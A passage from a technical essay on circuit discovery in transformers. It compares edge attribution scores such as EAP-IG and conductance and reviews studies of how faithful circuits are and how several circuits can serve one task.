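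$$s_{\text{cond}}(e) = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{dm_e}{dt}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_v y(x_t)\, dt$$

To check that conductance conserves flow, let $u(t)$ and $o(t)$ be the input and output of a component, and let $J$ and $g$ now vary with $t$. The scores of the incoming edges add up to the left side below, and those of the outgoing edges to the right side:

$$\int_0^1 \left(J \frac{du}{dt}\right)^{\!\top} g \, dt = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{do}{dt}\right)^{\!\top} g \, dt$$

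The two are equal because $do/dt = J\, du/dt$ at every point, so the linear prediction equals the true change. For the same reason, the scores in any cut add up to $\int_0^1 (dy/dt)\, dt$, the whole change in output.

The table compares the scores in the two small examples. The output rises by 8 in the first and by 1 in the second.

| Score | $M \to A$ | $M \to B$ | $X \to C$ | $C \to Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
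| Edge patching | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| EAP | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 8/3 | 16/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Conductance | 8/3 | 16/3 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG and conductance agree in the first example because every message there changes at a constant rate. In the second, $C$ changes fastest near the end, where the gradient is also largest, and EAP-IG misses a third of the credit on the edge from $C$ to $Y$. EAP-IG's scores also depend on the number of steps. With only five, it gives 1.44 and 0.88 instead of 1 and 2/3.

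The values 8/3 and 16/3 are also the limits that Shapley Flow approached in this example when many tiny sources replaced the original two. The graph is almost linear over a tiny step, so the order of the messages hardly matters. We can therefore think of conductance as Shapley Flow applied to a change that arrives in tiny steps, and we can compute it without following each path separately.

In practice, we would replace the integral with a sum, multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the message since the previous step. This takes about as many forward and backward passes as EAP-IG, and the remaining leak shrinks as we add steps. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) made a similar simplification for neurons in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. They proved that total conductance equals integrated gradients along the path that a hidden layer's activations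 take, so they could compute it with standard software. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies their version to a model that ranks documents in a search.

Conductance follows a straight line between two embeddings, and another path could divide the credit differently. Halfway along the line, the input is a blend of two names that corresponds to no word. Positive and negative effects at different points can also cancel out, as they can in Shapley Flow. Despite these weaknesses, conductance seems the best available compromise for getting edge credits that add up in a transformer.

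### How faithful are the circuits?

Researchers mostly use edge scores to choose circuits, and judge the scores by how well the circuits work. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt, corrupt every edge outside the circuit and measure performance $p$. If the full model's performance is $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{p - b'}{b - b'}$$

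A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, including the two names, the years and subject-verb agreement. They aimed to recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 percent of its edges. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, but circuits from edge patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

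Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can overlap strongly with one found by hand without being faithful. This weakens Syed and colleagues' evidence for EAP, which relied on such overlap. A greedy search over the scored edges gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges, so these tests evaluate the scores and the search together.

More recent tests on single prompts are less encouraging. Wu and Barez used EAP-IG because a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods had rated it the most effective. On the two-name task, a circuit of 1,000 edges recovered about 65 percent of GPT-2 small's performance when they averaged the scores over the whole dataset. When they built a separate circuit for each prompt, the circuits recovered less than 50 percent on average. On multiple-choice questions about astronomy, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, roughly a quarter of those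 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do better than a random choice of edges.

Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the failure to account for combined effects among edges. More steps did not help on the astronomy questions. This fits their explanation, because extra steps refine each edge's score but cannot show how edges work together. Smaller circuits do exist. Scores from a paraphrase of a prompt sometimes produced a faithful circuit where the original prompt's scores had failed. By sampling several candidates and keeping the best, Wu and Barez found circuits that used 1.3 percent of the edges and recovered about 60 percent of the performance on questions from the same benchmark.

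The faithfulness formula is unreliable on such questions because the gap between clean and corrupted performance can be small. In one case, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The formula gives more than 2, although the circuit's score was further from the model's clean score than the corrupted score was. Wu and Barez therefore use a measure that falls as the circuit's score moves away from the model's in either direction, and it gives this circuit 0.

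Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on small transformers whose circuits they know by construction. They trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. In 16 test cases, the median probability that it ranked a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit was 0.946. When edges did not exchange information, the median was 0.926. Interactions between edges therefore seem to help, but judging each edge separately works almost as well in these artificial cases.

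Researchers also use these scores on larger models, where the results are harder to check. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to find attention heads that appear when a language model learns to reason at length, then switched off about five to ten of them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, fell from 30.0 to 26.6 percent. In a model with 7 billion, it rose from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. The fall amounts to one problem and the rise to four. Park and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the heads matter for reasoning, but a change of one problem is weak support.

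### Several circuits for one task

The ranking of edges can change within what seems to be one task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun (2025) scored more than 79,000 edges of the language model Gemma-2-2b on addition. He divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and compared the edge rankings between groups. At a rank correlation of 0.6, the groups formed roughly five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into different clusters from problems with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. Swapping the lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A score averaged over all addition problems would hide these differences.

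A model can have several working circuits even for one set of prompts. Chen and colleagues found the two sets of edges mentioned earlier by adding a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two sets share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of the same sizes. As Chen and colleagues continued to 20 sets, the number of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a set of just three edges that performs the task, and after ruling out any one of the three, they could still find other good sets.

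These results need some caution because the test compares only the probabilities of two names, and setting all other edges to zero puts the model in a very unusual state. A search through so many possible sets may find some that pass the test but play little part in normal runs. The three-edge set in particular makes me suspect the test is too easy.

Chen and colleagues' other check suggests that the edges also interfere with one another. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The remaining edges included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second set, which gets every answer right on its own. Either the 96 missing edges were essential to the second set, or the thousands of additional edges disrupted it.

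No single ranking of edges can represent such alternatives. If we choose circuits by taking the highest-scoring edges, each circuit contains all the smaller ones, so two circuits with almost no edges in common cannot both come from the same ranking. Rankings by Shapley Flow credit or conductance have the same limitation, since neither score distinguishes the OR example from the AND example.
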